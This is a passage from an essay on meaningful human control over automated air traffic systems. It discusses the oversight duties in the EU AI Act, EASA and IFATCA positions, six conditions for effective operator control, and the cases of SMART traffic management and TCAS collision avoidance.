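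Air traffic control is one worked example. In the real-time layer, a controller can accept a recommendation, change it, override it, ask someone else to check it, or switch off the function. In the systemic layer, engineers and experienced controllers study the record of accepted and rejected recommendations. In the compliance layer, safety and audit staff can demand evidence and suspend a system. Suppose the software keeps solving conflicts in one sector by creating new ones in the next. Several controllers might each override it once and think little of it, but an engineer who reads all the records would see the pattern.

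The layers are a good answer to critics who think of oversight only as a last-second veto. The real-time layer is less convincing, because the same controller does the work and oversees the software, often during her busiest minutes. Participants in the 1993 experiment monitored badly when they had other tasks. Gaube and colleagues recognise that she could fail because of her workload, or because of confusion about what she should watch and what her supervisor should. They also write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, because backup systems let aircraft land if the main ones fail. That is too optimistic. Nielsen's equipment was partly working on the night of the Überlingen collision, and one person still couldn't oversee all of it.

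They wrote their illustrative example to try out a template, and haven't tested whether control centres that fill in the template become safer. They also concede that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

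The articles don't set a minimum time for a decision or protect an overseer who refuses, although "support" might cover some of that. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, because a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias.

For the most part, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to air traffic control. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic and the electricity supply, but not for air traffic. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes rules under EU aviation safety law, such as those for air traffic management equipment. The Act might still apply directly to other software in a control centre, such as a tool that evaluates controllers'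 performance.

The duties on high-risk systems have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers how to show that a machine-learning system works as intended, how people will work with it, and how to assess its ethics. It applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. Until EASA and the European Commission adopt such rules, a European air traffic authority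 has detailed guidance on AI oversight but few binding duties specific to it.

Hendrikse writes on allAfrica that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems. South Africa's regulator doesn't certify them, and has reported a shortage of skilled inspectors.

### What the controllers' federation wants

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) argues in *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) that the human operator should stay in control, with technology that amplifies her abilities instead of replacing them. Like Bainbridge, it objects to leaving operators whatever tasks designers couldn't automate. It also recommends dropping levels-of-automation scales, because they treat a system without an operator as the endpoint of automation.

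The federation's main argument is that a machine can work alone only if somebody controls all the conditions it will meet, and in aviation nobody can. The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on that, and designers' reliance on operators supports it. The argument is strongest for unusual situations. For a routine task under well-understood conditions, a machine can be safer than a person even if nobody completely controls its surroundings.

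IFATCA holds that all failure is human failure, since people design, buy and approve the technology. It argues that operators, supervisors, designers, managers and politicians share responsibility for the result, and that singling out one of them makes no sense. This view would protect controllers from becoming moral crumple zones, but it brings back the problem of many hands. If a display keeps showing old staffing data, fixing it has to be a particular person's job.

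### Six questions to ask

The evidence and arguments above suggest six conditions for saying that a person really controls what a system does.

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Time | Can she assess the case and act before it is too late, at the pace she actually works? |
| Information | Does she have the facts that would reveal a fault, including what the software left out? |
| Skill | Has she recently practised doing the task without the software? |
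| Authority | Can she refuse or change the action, and does her refusal take effect? |
| Protection for refusing | Can she refuse in good faith without losing pay, standing or her job? |
| A named owner of the design | Does a particular person understand the system's limits, answer for them, and have the power to change it? |

An operator needs time, information and skill to notice a fault and know what to do about it, and she needs authority for her refusal to take effect. Many rules, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, partly cover these requirements. Employers are more likely to overlook protection for operators who refuse, which has to be generous, as a simple calculation shows.

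Take the traffic manager with 200 recommendations a shift at his best, when he refuses 1.8 of the 2 seriously faulty ones on average. Suppose he also refuses 1 in 20 of the 198 sound ones by mistake, or 9.9 per shift. Of his 11.7 refusals, about 85 percent are mistaken. An employer who judges him by how often his refusals prove right will conclude that he is obstructive, and may train him to accept everything. Protection therefore has to cover honest refusals that turn out to be wrong. (The employer should also keep count of them, since someone who refused every recommendation would catch every fault and be no use at all.)

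The requirement for a named owner comes from the tracing condition. An operator usually can't give herself more time, better information or a different screen, so someone else must be responsible for providing them. Naming an owner who has no budget or power to change anything merely creates a crumple zone higher up.

An employer can check several of these conditions by planting known faults in a simulator and counting how many the operator notices, how many of those she acts on, and how often she acts in time. The product of those three rates is the chance that she stops a fault. If that chance is low, the employer can improve the conditions or stop treating the operator as a safeguard.

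### A traffic manager and a pilot

The table applies the six conditions to a traffic manager using recommendation software such as SMART and to a pilot who receives a TCAS command.

| Condition | Traffic manager | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often half an hour or more, but perhaps seconds per recommendation if many arrive together | About five seconds, enough to comply but not to evaluate the command |
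| Information | Enough only if he can see staffing, the forecast's uncertainty and the effect on other sectors | The command and a rough traffic display, but not what the other crew will do |
| Skill | He has to keep making plans without the software | Simulator practice in responding at once |
| Authority | He can reject a recommendation, though it may be unclear who can reverse one that others have accepted | She may disregard the command only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and may not manoeuvre the opposite way |
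| Protection for refusing | Depends on whether his employer holds delays and mistaken refusals against him | The exception for danger protects her, but she will have to justify using it |
| Named owner | Someone at the agency with power over the software and the pace of work | Split among standards bodies, manufacturers and regulators |

The traffic manager could have real control, because his work allows enough time for it, but whether he does depends on his employer's choices. Public accounts of SMART leave most of the six questions unanswered. The FAA says that staff review every recommendation, which establishes that they are present and have some authority. The agency would establish much more by publishing how long staff spend on each recommendation, how many faulty ones they catch, and who can withdraw SMART if its forecasts prove unreliable.

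The pilot doesn't have this kind of control, and giving it to her would bring back the danger of two crews manoeuvring into each other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use collision avoidance as an example and say that pilots can overrule the device, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own device. Under the stricter operating rule, however, a pilot who suspects that the other crew isn't complying still may not manoeuvre against her TCAS command, and has to rely on TCAS to reverse it.

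Almost all human control over a TCAS manoeuvre therefore comes from the people who earlier designed the logic, wrote the rule and trained the crews. That can be enough for meaningful human control, but it makes the lack of an owner more serious. During the long wait for better reversal logic, the people who understood the defect couldn't order the change, and the pilots who depended on the change couldn't speed it up.

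On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the TCAS collision-avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch. This removes very little human control, because pilots who flew the manoeuvre themselves could usually only follow the system's instructions. They still need to be able to disconnect the autopilot if it is flying the aircraft into danger, and for that they need recent practice at flying the manoeuvre by hand.
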